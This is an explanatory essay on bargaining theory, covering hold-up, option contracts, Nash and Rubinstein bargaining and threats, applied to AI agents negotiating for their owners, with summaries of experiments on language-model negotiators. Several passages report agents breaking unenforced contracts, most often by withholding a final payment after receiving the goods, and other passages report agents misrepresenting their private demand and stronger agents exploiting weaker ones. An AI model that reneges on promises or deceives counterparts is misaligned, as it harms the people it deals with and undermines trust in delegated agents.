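Having many parties makes a deal harder here only because each of them can veto it. In an ordinary market, a seller who asks too much loses the sale to someone else. Cramton and colleagues cite Gresik and Satterthwaite's calculation that six buyers and six sellers with uniformly distributed values achieve 99.31% of the possible gains from trade. If F could choose among many sites, each needing only one neighbour's consent, more neighbours would make a deal more likely.

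### Krier's bargaining club and self-assessed tax

Krier proposes a voluntary bargaining club to deal with hold-outs. Homeowners privately enter the lowest sum they would accept, and software turns these figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to the developer. If the developer accepts, every member receives the same clearing price. Krier argues that members do best to be honest, because an inflated figure can block the deal and doesn't increase their payout.

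This isn't true for every member. If everyone must consent and everyone receives the same price, that price must be at least the highest minimum any member enters, so the member who enters it sets the price. Suppose two homeowners would lose 40 and 60. If both report honestly, each receives 60, but if the second enters 75, each receives 75 as long as the developer still accepts. Members don't know who has the highest minimum, so anyone with a large loss has some reason to overstate it.

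Even if every member were honest, an offer to ten neighbours with a gain of 90 for each would fail in 65% of cases, because at least one member's minimum would be above 90. The club could fix its price in advance, which would remove the reason to exaggerate, but the price could still be too low for some members. It could instead pay members their own stated minimums, but then everyone would exaggerate. Or it could accept any offer that covers the total loss and divide the money equally, but some members would then receive less than they lost and might refuse to join. The club would still save a developer from negotiating with each homeowner separately, and it might work well in small groups.

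Krier suggests charging people who repeatedly name very high prices a fee modelled on the Harberger tax, under which owners regularly pay a percentage of the value they claim. Such a tax reduces padding. In the example at the start of this section, W loses 60 and asks 80. If W must pay 20% of its asking price whether or not F buys, its best price falls to 70. At 40%, it falls to 60, W's true loss.

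No single tax rate leads every owner to ask for exactly what they would lose, though. At 40%, an owner who would lose 20 asks 40, and an owner who would lose 90 asks 75. If the rules force owners to sell at the price they name, the second owner may have to give up quiet for less than it is worth to them. W also pays 24 a night for quiet that the law had already granted it. The tax avoids the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem by dropping the condition that nobody expects to lose by taking part. The burden would be heaviest for people who badly need quiet and have little cash.

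Krier would also require any coalition that vetoes a project to reimburse the people harmed by the veto. The coalition would then have to take those people's losses into account, but they would have a reason to exaggerate their losses. The requirement would also weaken homeowners' original right, since they would have to pay to use their veto.

### How language-model agents bargain with private information

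Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested how language model agents bargain when one side has private information. A seller and a buyer had to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment. Each unit cost the seller 30, and the buyer could resell it for 60. Only the buyer knew whether expected demand was 80 units or 40, and the seller considered the two equally likely. They took turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. Both agents received the profit formulas and instructions to reject any contract that would lose them money.

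The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply to Liang and Xu's setting, because a profitable deal is always available and only the buyer has private information. In their benchmark equilibrium, the two sides agree after 1.25 rounds on average and lose almost nothing.

The full programme had 9,840 negotiations and nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the 2,160 core negotiations, each model bargained against a copy of itself. The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the greatest possible surplus, before subtracting any cost of delay. Poor contract terms caused about 63% of the shortfall and failed negotiations about 24%. Contracts that lost money for one side accounted for the rest.

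The agents took 2.98 rounds on average, more than twice the benchmark. The experiment penalized delay by multiplying each side's profit by a factor below 1 for every round after the first. With a factor of 0.9, a deal in the third round keeps 81% of its value, and with 0.4 it keeps only 16%. The agents lost between 21% and 34% of the greatest possible surplus to delay, depending on the factors. Real firms might lose much less, because a round between AI agents takes seconds, and Liang and Xu treat the figure as a stress test. When they removed the penalty, the agents bargained for 4.02 rounds instead of 3.39, with no significant change in efficiency.

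The buyers did not hide their demand well. When they made the opening offer, high-demand buyers asked for 77.8 units on average and low-demand buyers for 41.6, which largely revealed which type they were. Liang and Xu also classified the strategy behind each turn and found that high-demand buyers posed as low-demand ones in roughly 14% of turns. They did so least when they were impatient, even though that is when they have the most reason to, according to the benchmark. Some of the agents' high efficiency may therefore come from candour, and agents that learned to hide more might lose more deals.

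More capable models created more value. The three flagships achieved 98.9% of the possible surplus, the mid-tier models 96.4% and the baseline models 91.0%. In 19.2% of negotiations between baseline models, one side accepted a contract that lost it money. This happened in 0.6% of mid-tier negotiations and never with flagships. Almost all of these contracts came from two older models without built-in reasoning. Of the factors the experiment varied, capability had by far the largest effect on efficiency, but together they explained only about 7% of the variation between negotiations.

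The company behind a model predicted who gained from a deal more reliably than the model's rank did. When models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer's average share of the surplus was 40% for OpenAI, 50% for Google and 70% for Alibaba. Because both sides used the same model, these figures show whether a model's bargaining favours buyers or sellers, not how strong the model is. Liang and Xu therefore also matched the three companies' flagships against each other in 1,440 negotiations, all of which ended in a deal. Google's Gemini-3-Pro took 66.7% of the surplus as buyer and 47.9% as seller, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took 54.7% and 43.3%. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3% as seller, and the total surplus was smaller when it sold.

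When models from different companies swapped the roles of buyer and seller, the buyer's share changed by 7 to 18 percentage points. When GPT-5.2 and the weaker GPT-5-mini swapped roles, it changed by about 17 points, and GPT-5.2 did better in both roles. The patience that the instructions assigned to each side had a larger effect than either swap. The matches between companies used only flagship models, so they do not show whether a weak model from one company can out-bargain a strong model from another. Liang and Xu could not tell what in the models' training caused the differences between companies, and they expect the exact shares to change as the companies update their models.

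## How unenforceable promises and clashing demands waste gains

Two agents can waste gains from a deal even if they know each other's figures exactly and courts enforce every contract they sign, because the contract may leave something out. Nobody can list every event in advance, and there are some facts a court cannot check.

### Hold-up

Suppose F needs a cooling unit from a supplier, agent S. The standard unit is worth 10 to F. S can adapt it to F's building at a cost of 8. The adapted unit is worth 22 to F but nothing to anyone else. Adapting the unit is efficient because it adds 12 of value for a cost of 8.

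S must pay the 8 to adapt the unit before the two agree on a price. Once it has paid, F can offer 1. S loses 7 if it accepts and 8 if it refuses, so it accepts. If S foresees this, it won't adapt the unit, and the two agents miss out on a joint gain of 4. Economists call this hold-up, where one party takes advantage of a partner who has already made an irreversible investment.

Even if F and S always divided the unit's value equally, S would still not invest, because adapting would raise its income from 5 to 11, and the extra 6 would not cover the cost.

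When an investor can choose how much to spend, hold-up may shrink the investment rather than stop it. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a film studio that can build docks for one supplier's equipment at four levels. The last column below adds the case in which the studio keeps half the value of the deal.

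| Level | Value of the deal | Cost of the docks | Value minus cost | Studio's result with half the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| 1 | 145 | 15 | 130 | 57.5 |
| 2 | 167.5 | 30 | 137.5 | 53.75 |
| 3 | 172.5 | 45 | 127.5 | 41.25 |

Level 2 is efficient, but a studio that keeps half does best at level 1. The studio would build nothing if the supplier could take everything.

In the earlier proof of the Coase theorem, one side could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer without any loss of efficiency. Here the investment comes before the offer, so efficiency depends on who makes the offer. An investor that names the price keeps the whole gain and therefore invests the efficient amount. This means no efficiency is lost when a strong investor deals with a weak partner. But a small supplier that must fit its product to one powerful customer has good reason not to invest, because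 the customer can name the price afterward.

### Option contracts between people and between AI agents

A contract under which F pays 15 for an adapted unit and nothing otherwise would solve this only if a court could tell whether S did the work. A fixed price of 15 would be worse than no contract, because S would collect it either way and so would not adapt. F would then refuse to pay 15 for a unit worth 10, and they would lose even the ordinary sale.

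An option avoids both problems. After seeing the unit, F may buy it for 15 or walk away. F buys only if the unit is worth more than 15, so S has to adapt it to make a sale, and each side gains 7. But this works only if F can't make a new offer after letting the option lapse. If it can, it will offer 1 for the adapted unit, and S will accept.

People do not behave quite like this. *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?* (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2011) ran the game with 960 participants, using the figures above in euros. Sellers invested in 41.5% of pairs without a contract and in 67.2% with a renegotiable option, although the buyer was free to set the price in both cases. Hoppe and Schmitz think the contract gave people a benchmark for what they were entitled to. In a related experiment, *Reference Points in Renegotiations* (Bartling and Schmidt, 2012) found that an initial contract has a highly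 significant effect when a buyer and a seller renegotiate.

Yao and colleagues repeated the game with two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. They told each agent to maximise its firm's profit and said the two firms would never meet again. The 1,440 games covered 96 business scenarios, five sets of rules and three pairings of seller and buyer. One set of rules only mentioned 15 as a common, non-binding price.

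| Rules | Does theory predict investment? | People who invested | AI agents that invested | Agents' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | No | 41.5% | 0% | 10 |
| Reference price | No | Not tested | 0% | 10 |
| Fixed price | No | 23.4% | 0% | 0 |
| Option without renegotiation | Yes | 90.9% | 100% | 14 |
| Renegotiable option | No | 67.2% | 0% | 10 |

The remedy failed because the buyers would not have paid for the investment. No seller adapted under the renegotiable option, so Yao and colleagues separately asked buyer agents what they would do if a seller had adapted. No buyer used the option, and none offered more than 1, even when the figures were tripled and the adapted unit was worth 66. The sellers expected this, and one wrote, "Adapting would cost 8 with no revenue gain, so I don't adapt."

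The models might have been repeating a memorised textbook answer. To test this, Yao and colleagues changed the figures so that the buyer would use the option even for a standard unit, and adapting would only add cost. None of the 48 sellers in those games adapted. In another version, they removed the instruction to maximise profit, and investment did not change. The comparison with people is less exact because the two experiments used different procedures. Only two models played the main games, and a firm that expects to deal with the same supplier again might not offer 1.

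The price of the option also matters to F. At 15, F gains 7, but without a contract it could buy the standard unit for almost nothing and gain 9 or 10. A powerful buyer that could still trade without a contract would therefore refuse to sign at 15. But at a price of 11, F would gain 11 and S would gain 3, so even a buyer that can dictate terms has a reason to bind itself by contract.

Ruling out renegotiation may be the hardest part. If S has adapted the unit and F has let the option lapse, the unit is worth 22 to F and nothing to S, so both want a new deal. Parties can ordinarily replace a contract if both agree. To protect S's investment, a court or software would have to block a sale that both sides want at that moment.

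In a separate test, Yao and colleagues made the agent the investor and a pricing program its partner. Opus and Sol chose the best investment level in all 768 decisions, which was the efficient level when they named the price and zero when the program did. Two smaller models wasted much of their bargaining power when they named the price and knew only the rules. GPT-5.6 Luna gave up an average of 88.9 of an attainable 137, mostly by offering far more than the program required, and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave up 31.8.

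### Promises that nobody enforces

A promise may go unenforced even when the contract spells it out, for instance because a lawsuit would cost more than the sum at stake. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do in that situation. A customer and a caterer negotiated a contract in ordinary language, then took turns paying and delivering for eleven weeks, with nothing forcing either to keep its word.

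Sajja and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol ready-made contracts and paired them with a program that kept its side as long as they kept theirs. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract in 90% of games, typically by withholding the last payment once it had all the food. As suppliers, the three models broke it in 16% to 42% of games. Breaches stayed common even when the contract was easy to fulfil. Telling agents not to break the contract first, or telling them they would deal with the partner again, sharply reduced breaches but also lowered the agents' earnings.

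Withholding payment wastes gains when suppliers learn to expect it and turn down contracts that would have benefited both sides. The withheld money itself isn't wasted, since the customer still has it. Agents also added no clauses for foreseeable trouble, such as spoilt ingredients, unless Sajja and colleagues prompted them. In one setting with very unpredictable supplies, only three of nine model pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides on average.

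### Contracts that agents write for themselves

If broken promises are the problem, agents might do better with self-enforcing contracts. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a board game called CT-Bench. Two players cross a four-by-four board of red and blue squares, and each step uses up a chip of the square's colour. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each also gets two green chips for the neutral squares. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip left, and a player that doesn't reach it gets nothing.

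Both players can finish alone on some boards, neither can on others, and only the red player can on the rest. In the main version, players promise to pay for some of each other's later steps. They can break these promises, and on average they broke about a third of them. A player that controls the squares next to the goal has the strongest incentive to break its promises, because it no longer needs its partner once its own route is safe.

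Wyse and colleagues let the players negotiate one of three contracts before the first move:

- Under a coded contract, the players list squares that they will pay for. The software transfers the chip when the partner steps on a listed square, and a player that cannot supply the chip scores zero.
- Under a plain-language contract, they make the same kind of agreement, but another AI model reads the whole negotiation at every turn and decides whether it covers the move.
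- Under a points contract, each can promise the other up to 20 of its points if it finishes. The software transfers them at the end.

Six models played against copies of themselves, with these average results:

| Contract | Joint score, as a share of the maximum | Games in which both finished |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 60% |
| Points | 78% | 62% |
| Plain language | 75% | 57% |
| Coded | 89% | 79% |

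Under the plain-language contract, players covered about as many squares as under the coded one. But on boards where each needed the other, they then proposed fewer than half as many additional deals, often because they thought the contract was enough when it usually wasn't. Poor judging does not explain the weak result for plain language, since the judge made only 3 errors in the 1,155 moves it approved.

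In another version, players swapped chips on the spot, so they had less need to trust each other. The coded contract raised the joint score in that version only from 81% to 84%, so much of its value in the main version seems to come from making promises safe to rely on.

On boards where only the red player could finish alone, the coded contract raised the weaker blue player's average score by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. Without a contract, the two players never both scored more than they could have alone, and with the coded contract they did so in only 6% of games. The contract raised the combined score but gave the stronger player little reason to sign. A more skilful player might have asked for something in return for its help. The six models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were well behind the frontier by 2026, and most played each board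 only once.

### When both sides commit to too much

Even a complete, enforceable contract requires both sides to agree to it. Suppose F gains 100 from a noisy night, W loses 60, and both know it. F's owner tells its agent to pay at most 70, and W's owner tells its agent to accept no less than 90. If neither agent can change its instructions, they make no deal, the night stays quiet, and they lose a surplus of 40.

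Each owner may have had a good reason to insist. A price of 80 would give each side 20. If F insists on 70, it gets 30 if W gives in and nothing if W doesn't, which is a good bet if F thinks W will give in more than two-thirds of the time. The same calculation applies to W if it insists on 90. If both are that optimistic, they both insist and neither gets anything.

Language-model agents can reach this kind of deadlock without fixed instructions. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), two driving agents announced claims that had to total no more than 1 for them to agree. In one run, the total fell from 1.05 to 1, and the agents agreed. In another, the agents kept confronting each other while their claims moved further apart. *Sharing the Road* (2026) also describes a negotiation that stayed deadlocked for five rounds while both agents kept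 justifying their positions.

### Agents that can read each other's decision procedures

Unlike people, programs can inspect each other's reasoning before they bargain, by exchanging source code. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) examines how much this would help. In its example, principals A and B each send an AI assistant to choose a meeting time. Slot 1 is worth 3 to A and 1 to B, slot 2 is worth 1 to A and 3 to B, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants pick different slots, the principals don't meet and both get zero.

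Principals A and B each submit a program that can read the other's program before choosing a meeting slot. This alone does not prevent a clash. A may expect B's program to give way to one that always picks slot 1, while B expects A's to give way to one that always picks slot 2. A then submits a program that always picks slot 1, B submits one that always picks slot 2, and they fail to meet.

DiGiovanni and colleagues add a second step, which they call renegotiation:

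1. Each program works out what the two original programs would do.
2. If the result is wasteful, each program names a set of better outcomes that it would accept. The set can depend on the other's program.
3. If the sets overlap, both programs carry out one of the best outcomes in the overlap. Otherwise the original result stands.

Suppose A's program accepts slots 1 and 3, and B's accepts slots 2 and 3. They meet in slot 3, and each principal gets 1 instead of 0.

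A loses nothing by accepting slot 3 if its program does so only when A would otherwise get something worse. Slot 3 also gives B no more than B's worst efficient outcome, so B has no new reason to hold out against slot 1. If A also accepted slot 2, B could stop accepting slot 1 and get a payoff of 3 from slot 2.

The theorem generalises this. For any program that might leave a player with less, there is an extended version that the player likes at least as well, given its beliefs. If everyone uses the extended versions, each player *i* gets at least

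*mᵢ = the smallest uᵢ(a) over all efficient outcomes a*,

where *uᵢ(a)* is player *i*'s payoff from outcome *a*. DiGiovanni and colleagues call these payoffs the Pareto meet minimum. In the meeting example, the minimum is 1 for each principal.

That guarantee falls short of efficiency. A coin toss between slots 1 and 2 would give each principal 2 on average. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players may fail to improve on the guaranteed minimum even if they renegotiate repeatedly. The guarantee also doesn't help F and W when they are only dividing money. Their efficient deals include a price of 60, which leaves W with no gain, and a price of 100, which leaves F with none, so the guaranteed gain is zero for both, the same as with no deal.

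The proof also depends on strong assumptions. Players can read each other's source code exactly and recognise whether a program follows the renegotiation template. They know each other's payoffs, so there is none of the private information discussed in the previous section, and they submit their programs at the same time. Each player must also be certain that the other's program won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

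### Whether a weaker agent could inspect a stronger one

Exact reading is realistic for short programs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives machine-checked proofs of the outcome for every pair in a library of eight simple programs. Language models can write such programs, and in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) their code analysed an opponent's code and adapted to it. But a language model itself is a neural network with billions of numerical settings, and a weaker agent could not work out from these how a stronger one will bargain.

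The stronger agent might learn much more from inspecting the weaker one than the weaker one learns from inspecting it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a more capable agent is better placed to find a flaw in its counterpart and build a strategy around it. Even equal access to information can favour the stronger side. In one CT-Bench test with GPT-4.1, Wyse and colleagues either showed both players each other's position, chips and best route or hid them from both. Under points contracts, the player that could finish alone negotiated a net gain of 12.9 points when the information was visible and 5.1 when it was hidden. This player's advantage came from its position on the board rather than its skill, and seeing how much its partner needed help let it get more points for that help.

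Being able to read a commitment can be a weakness. If, before B has chosen, A publishes a program that always picks slot 1, B's best reply is to accept slot 1, which gives B a payoff of 1 and A a payoff of 3. The meeting is efficient, but B would have been in a stronger position if A had known that B could not read the program.

A weaker agent may not need to understand the stronger one, though. Both could hand the decision to short programs that run on a neutral computer. The weaker agent would then only have to check that the other program matches a standard template, which takes little skill. It could refuse to renegotiate with any program that didn't match. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that smart contracts, agreements that run as code on a blockchain, could carry out such conditional commitments. The coded contracts in CT-Bench were also short, and both players had to accept the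 final text.

This protects the weaker agent only if the neutral computer controls what is at stake, such as money held in escrow. If the stronger agent can ignore the result, it has only made another promise. Whether law can bind such an agent is a separate question. In a dispute purely over money, the weaker agent would still have to bargain for any share above zero.

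## How unequal power divides the gains from a deal

When F gains 100 from a noisy night and W, which holds the right to quiet, loses 60, a deal at any price between 60 and 100 is efficient. Efficiency alone therefore can't predict how they will split the surplus of 40. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) says that economists for years attributed the split to a vague notion of "bargaining ability". Game theory later replaced this notion with measurable factors, such as patience and what each side has to fall back on.

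### Nash's solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, set out conditions that a bargain between two rational parties should meet, and proved that only one bargain meets them all. He measured what each party gains over the disagreement point in units of satisfaction, or utility. In plain words, his conditions are:

- The parties never settle on a deal if another would give both of them more.
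- If the possible deals look the same from either side, both gain equally. Nash describes this as equal bargaining skill.
- If the parties would pick a certain deal from a long list, they still pick it after someone strikes other deals off the list.
- Measuring one party's utility in different units makes no difference to the deal.

The deal that meets these conditions is the one with the largest product of the two parties' gains. To prove this, Nash chose units in which that deal gives each party a gain of 1. In those units, no possible deal has gains that add up to more than 2, because a lottery between such a deal and the first one would give a larger product. All the possible deals therefore fit inside a larger, symmetric set in which no gains add up to more than 2. The parties would pick a gain of 1 each from that larger set, since it is both efficient and equal. Removing the extra deals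 does not change their choice.

If F and W value money at its face value, the product of their gains is (100 − *p*) × (*p* − 60). At a price of 70, the product is 30 × 10 = 300, and at 80 it reaches its maximum of 20 × 20 = 400. They settle at 80 and gain 20 each.

Nash also gave an example without money. Bill hands Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife in return. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, but Bill gives it up as part of the trade for the pen, which is worth 10 to him. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. Each person's utility has its own arbitrary scale, so Bill's larger number doesn't mean that he does better than Jack.

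A bargainer that needs the deal more can get a worse price, even when both sides are equally skilled. Suppose W is risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of its profit, so that a certain 10 is as good to W as an even chance of 40 or nothing. The price then falls from 80 to about 73, because W is less willing to risk losing the deal. Miklánek's lecture slides, *Game Theory*, list risk aversion alongside bargaining power as a reason for an unequal split.

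To represent unequal bargaining power directly, economists drop the condition about equal skill and give each side a weight. F and W then choose the price that maximises

(100 − *p*)ᵃ × (*p* − 60)¹⁻ᵃ,

where *a* is F's weight. The solution gives F the fraction *a* of the surplus. Equal weights of 0.5 lead back to a price of 80. If F's weight is 0.8, F gains 32, W gains 8, and the price is 68. The machines run in both cases. But the weight only records that F is stronger, without explaining why.

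### How patience sets the shares

Rubinstein offered an explanation in 1982, in a model that Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe. Two parties take turns making offers, for as long as they like, and delay makes any deal worth less to them. A party's discount factor is the fraction of a deal's value that remains after one round of waiting. If *d1* is the discount factor of whoever makes the first offer and *d2* is the other side's, the first proposer's share of the surplus is

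(1 − *d2*) / (1 − *d1·d2*).

Suppose F makes the first offer. F's discount factor, *d1*, is 0.95 and W's, *d2*, is 0.8, perhaps because W has bills to pay. Let *x* be the share F keeps when it proposes, and *y* the share W keeps when W proposes. W can refuse F's offer and get *y* a round later, which is worth *d2·y* to W now. F therefore offers that much, so *x* = 1 − *d2·y*. By the same reasoning, *y* = 1 − *d1·x*. Solving the two equations gives the formula, and F's share is 0.2/0.24, or about 83%. F gains 33.3, W gains 6.7, and the price is about 66.7.

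F and W agree in the first round because neither can gain by waiting. W could turn down its 16.7% and propose a deal that gave it 20.8%, but after a round's delay that would be worth only 16.7% to W. If F asked for more than 83%, W would refuse and F would get 79% a round later, which is worth 75% to F now. So when both know each other's values and patience, inequality changes the split but no surplus is lost.

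The model has no other equilibrium. Let *M* be the most that W could get in any equilibrium when W proposes, and *m* the least that F could get when F proposes. W will accept anything above *d2·M*, so *m* is at least 1 − *d2·M*. F can refuse W's offer and wait to propose, so *M* is at most 1 − *d1·m*. Together, these bounds imply that F can't get less than the formula gives. The same argument with "most" and "least" swapped shows that F can't get more.

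Going first helps only a little, since F would still get 79% if W made the first offer. As the time between offers shrinks, this advantage disappears and F's share approaches *r2*/(*r1* + *r2*), where *r1* and *r2* are the rates at which delay reduces the deal's value to F and W, respectively. Here that is about 81%, so F's greater patience has the same effect as a weight of 0.81 in Nash's formula. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) show in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* that Nash's solution also emerges when the parties hurry because talks might break down. Faster negotiation between AI agents would not even out the shares, because only the ratio between the two rates matters.

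Some details of the model strongly affect the split. If each round costs F a fixed 1 and W a fixed 2, F takes the whole 40 when it makes the first offer. If the costs are swapped, F keeps only 1. In theory, an agent that pays slightly less for computing power per round could take almost everything. If both pay the same small amount, there are many equilibria, some of which involve delay.

Rounding can also make the prediction fail. If two parties can split a dollar only into whole cents, and both have discount factors above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein think real bargainers rarely judge patience that finely. That might not be true of software that makes an offer every second, because a one-second delay barely reduces the value of a deal.

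### How people and language models split the gains

Patience does seem to help bargainers in real markets. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites a study of more than 25 million negotiations on eBay, in which more patient buyers got lower prices. But people also care about fairness. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave players unequal discount factors and found that learning, rationality and fairness all affected the result. Its model fit the data only when it included a bias toward refusing unequal offers.

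Language models respond to patience in the right direction, but much less than the theory predicts. In the supply-chain experiment by Liang and Xu, both agents knew both discount factors:

| Discount factors (buyer, seller) | Buyer's predicted share | Buyer's actual share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.9 | 13% | 40% |
| 0.9, 0.4 | 91% | 71% |

The experiment's main factors together explained only about 15% of the variation in the split, and patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation. Who made the first offer hardly mattered. Since only the buyer knew the demand, the experiment is not a pure test of Rubinstein's theory.

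A principal can also instruct its agent to bargain as if the principal were more patient than it is. Liang and Xu assumed that the principal's true discount factor was 0.7 and found that seven of the nine models earned more as sellers when instructed to use 0.9. For buyers, the best setting varied by model. The other agent took the stated figure as fact in these games, but a real counterpart might doubt it.

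*Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) describes a bargaining agent that starts from Rubinstein's formula but offers a human at least 37% of the money at stake and another AI agent at least 26%. It sets these minimums because people turn down lopsided offers even when that costs them money. W's share under the formula was only 17%. People's willingness to reject a bad offer can therefore get them a larger share, but they might lose that protection by sending an AI agent that accepts any profit.

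### When an outside option changes the price

Suppose now that F and W are equally patient and are negotiating over a long series of nights, each of which passes without a deal while they talk. If they exchange offers quickly, they settle at a price close to 80. If F finds another source of income, the effect on the price depends on whether F must end the talks to get it. In the table, F either moves its work to another site for good, which ends the talks, or rents out its idle hall on quiet nights while they continue.

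| F's other income | F's gain from a deal with W | Price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 |
| 15 a night from another site | 20 | 80 |
| 15 a night from the idle hall | 27.5 | 72.5 |
| 30 a night from another site | 30 | 70 |
| 30 a night from the idle hall | 35 | 65 |

Rent from the hall changes the disagreement point. F starts from 15, and the two share the remaining 25 equally. The other site is an outside option. At 15 a night it has no effect, because W knows F would rather stay and get 20. At 30 a night F would leave rather than accept 20, so W has to match the 30 but doesn't need to offer more. If the site paid more than 40, F would move there, which would be efficient.

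Treating outside alternatives as the disagreement point can give the wrong price. In an exercise from Miklánek's slides, a worker would bring a firm 30 euros an hour and could earn 10 elsewhere. The firm could instead hire someone less productive and make a profit of 10. If these alternatives are the disagreement point, the surplus is 10, and with equal power the two sides split it evenly, for a wage of 15. If the worker's other offer rose to 14, this method would raise the wage to 17. In the alternating-offers model the wage would stay at about 15, because a threat to leave for 14 would not be credible.

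The split also depends on when a party can leave. The model behind these results lets a party leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to keep it. According to Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, Shaked studied markets where a party can leave as soon as the other side refuses its offer, such as fast trading by telephone. In those markets, the theory allows "This is my final offer" to be either credible or not. Anyone designing a trading platform for AI agents would be choosing between these rules, perhaps without realising how much they affect the split.

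Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, tested whether language models use bargaining advantages such as a strong outside option. A buyer willing to pay up to $235,000 for a house negotiated with a seller who would accept $225,000. In six scenarios, the instructions gave one or both sides a strong or weak outside option and more or less time pressure. When the agents also had details of the house and the market, GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000, the seller's minimum, in all six scenarios. GPT-4.1-nano's was $235,000, the buyer's maximum, in five of them, including one where the seller was the weak side. People who negotiated over the same house without any assigned advantage typically settled in the middle. The four models in the study were small and are now well out of date, so larger current models may use their advantages better.

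### Why threats pay and what they waste

Nash's original paper leaves out threats because it assumes that neither party can affect the other without the other's consent. His *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950) extends the theory to two-person games in general. When the parties can hurt each other, they can partly choose their own disagreement point.

With money payments and equal weights, F ends up with

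(*T* + *f* − *w*)/2,

where *T* is the total with a deal, and *f* and *w* are what F and W get without one. F gains 50 cents from each dollar it adds to its own fallback, and just as much from each dollar it takes off W's. It therefore pays F to threaten anything that would hurt W more than F.

Suppose F could contest all of W's planning applications if the talks failed, which would cost F 2 and W 20. The disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (−2, −20). F now gets 29 from the deal and W gets 11, so the price falls from 80 to 71 even though F files no objections.

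But F may have to spend money to make the threat believable. Suppose either side could hire lawyers for 6 and then threaten the other in this way. After paying the lawyers, they would end up with these amounts:

| | W hires no lawyers | W hires lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| **F hires no lawyers** | F 20, W 20 | F 11, W 23 |
| **F hires lawyers** | F 23, W 11 | F 14, W 14 |

Each side does better by hiring lawyers, whatever the other does. If both hire them, the threats cancel out, the price returns to 80, and the two sides have wasted 12 of the 40 on lawyers. The machines still run, so the final deal looks efficient. If W can't afford lawyers, the waste is only 6, but W is left with 11.

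W might also ignore F's threat, because once the talks had failed, F would lose 2 and gain nothing by contesting the applications. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein assume that a bargainer ignores a threat unless the other side would want to carry it out. F could make its threat credible with a program that filed the objections automatically, if W could verify that F could not switch it off.

F could also do some harm each night while the talks continue. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, changed Rubinstein's model so that the players' actions determine what each gets in every round without a deal. If the players are patient enough, there can be several equilibria, some with delay, even though both players are fully rational and fully informed. Immediate agreement is therefore much less certain when each party can choose how much waiting hurts the other.

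### What a weak party can get when the two want different things

F and W have been dividing money, where one side's gain is the other's loss. A weak party may do better if the two sides care about different things. Tomasik gives an example in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk. Two movements are racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, and the winner will decide the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering of wild animals, even if most habitats disappear. Each side values winning at 100 and losing at 0.

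If the welfarists and the ecologists each have a 50% chance of winning, fighting is worth 50 to each side. But the welfarists could agree to remove only the animals the ecologists care about least, such as many insects, and to keep some of every species. Tomasik supposes each side would value this compromise at 60.

He then gives the ecologists an 80% chance of winning. As an illustration, he assumes that if the welfarists get a value of *A*, the most the ecologists can get is

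100 − *A*²/100.

The ecologists lose little from their first concessions on this curve. Raising the welfarists' payoff from 0 to 20 lowers the ecologists' payoff by only 4, while raising it from 80 to 100 lowers theirs by 36. Tomasik applies Nash's solution, with the expected results of a fight as the disagreement point, and finds a compromise worth about 88 to the ecologists and 34 to the welfarists. The table gives the exact solution for both balances of power on this curve.

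| Chance of winning (ecologists, welfarists) | Value of fighting | Value of compromise | Gain from compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 50, 50 | 63, 61 | 13, 11 |
| 80%, 20% | 80, 20 | 89, 33 | 9, 13 |

The welfarists, as the weaker side, still do much worse than they would with equal power, getting 33 instead of 61. But they get well over the 20 they could expect from a fight, because the ecologists lose little by meeting the welfarists' most important demands. Each side has its own scale, so the gains of 9 and 13 don't mean that the welfarists benefit more. If the two sides wanted exactly opposite things, the curve would be a straight line, and the welfarists could get no more than 20 unless the fight itself wasted resources or was risky.

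A weak party can also gain leverage if it can help the stronger party at little loss to itself. Tomasik imagines one agent that wants only paperclips and another, half as powerful, that wants only staples. Normally the staple-maker would get a third of the resources. If it could fit paperclips inside its staples, it could offer to do so in return for more than a third, and there would still be more paperclips in total than under the normal split.

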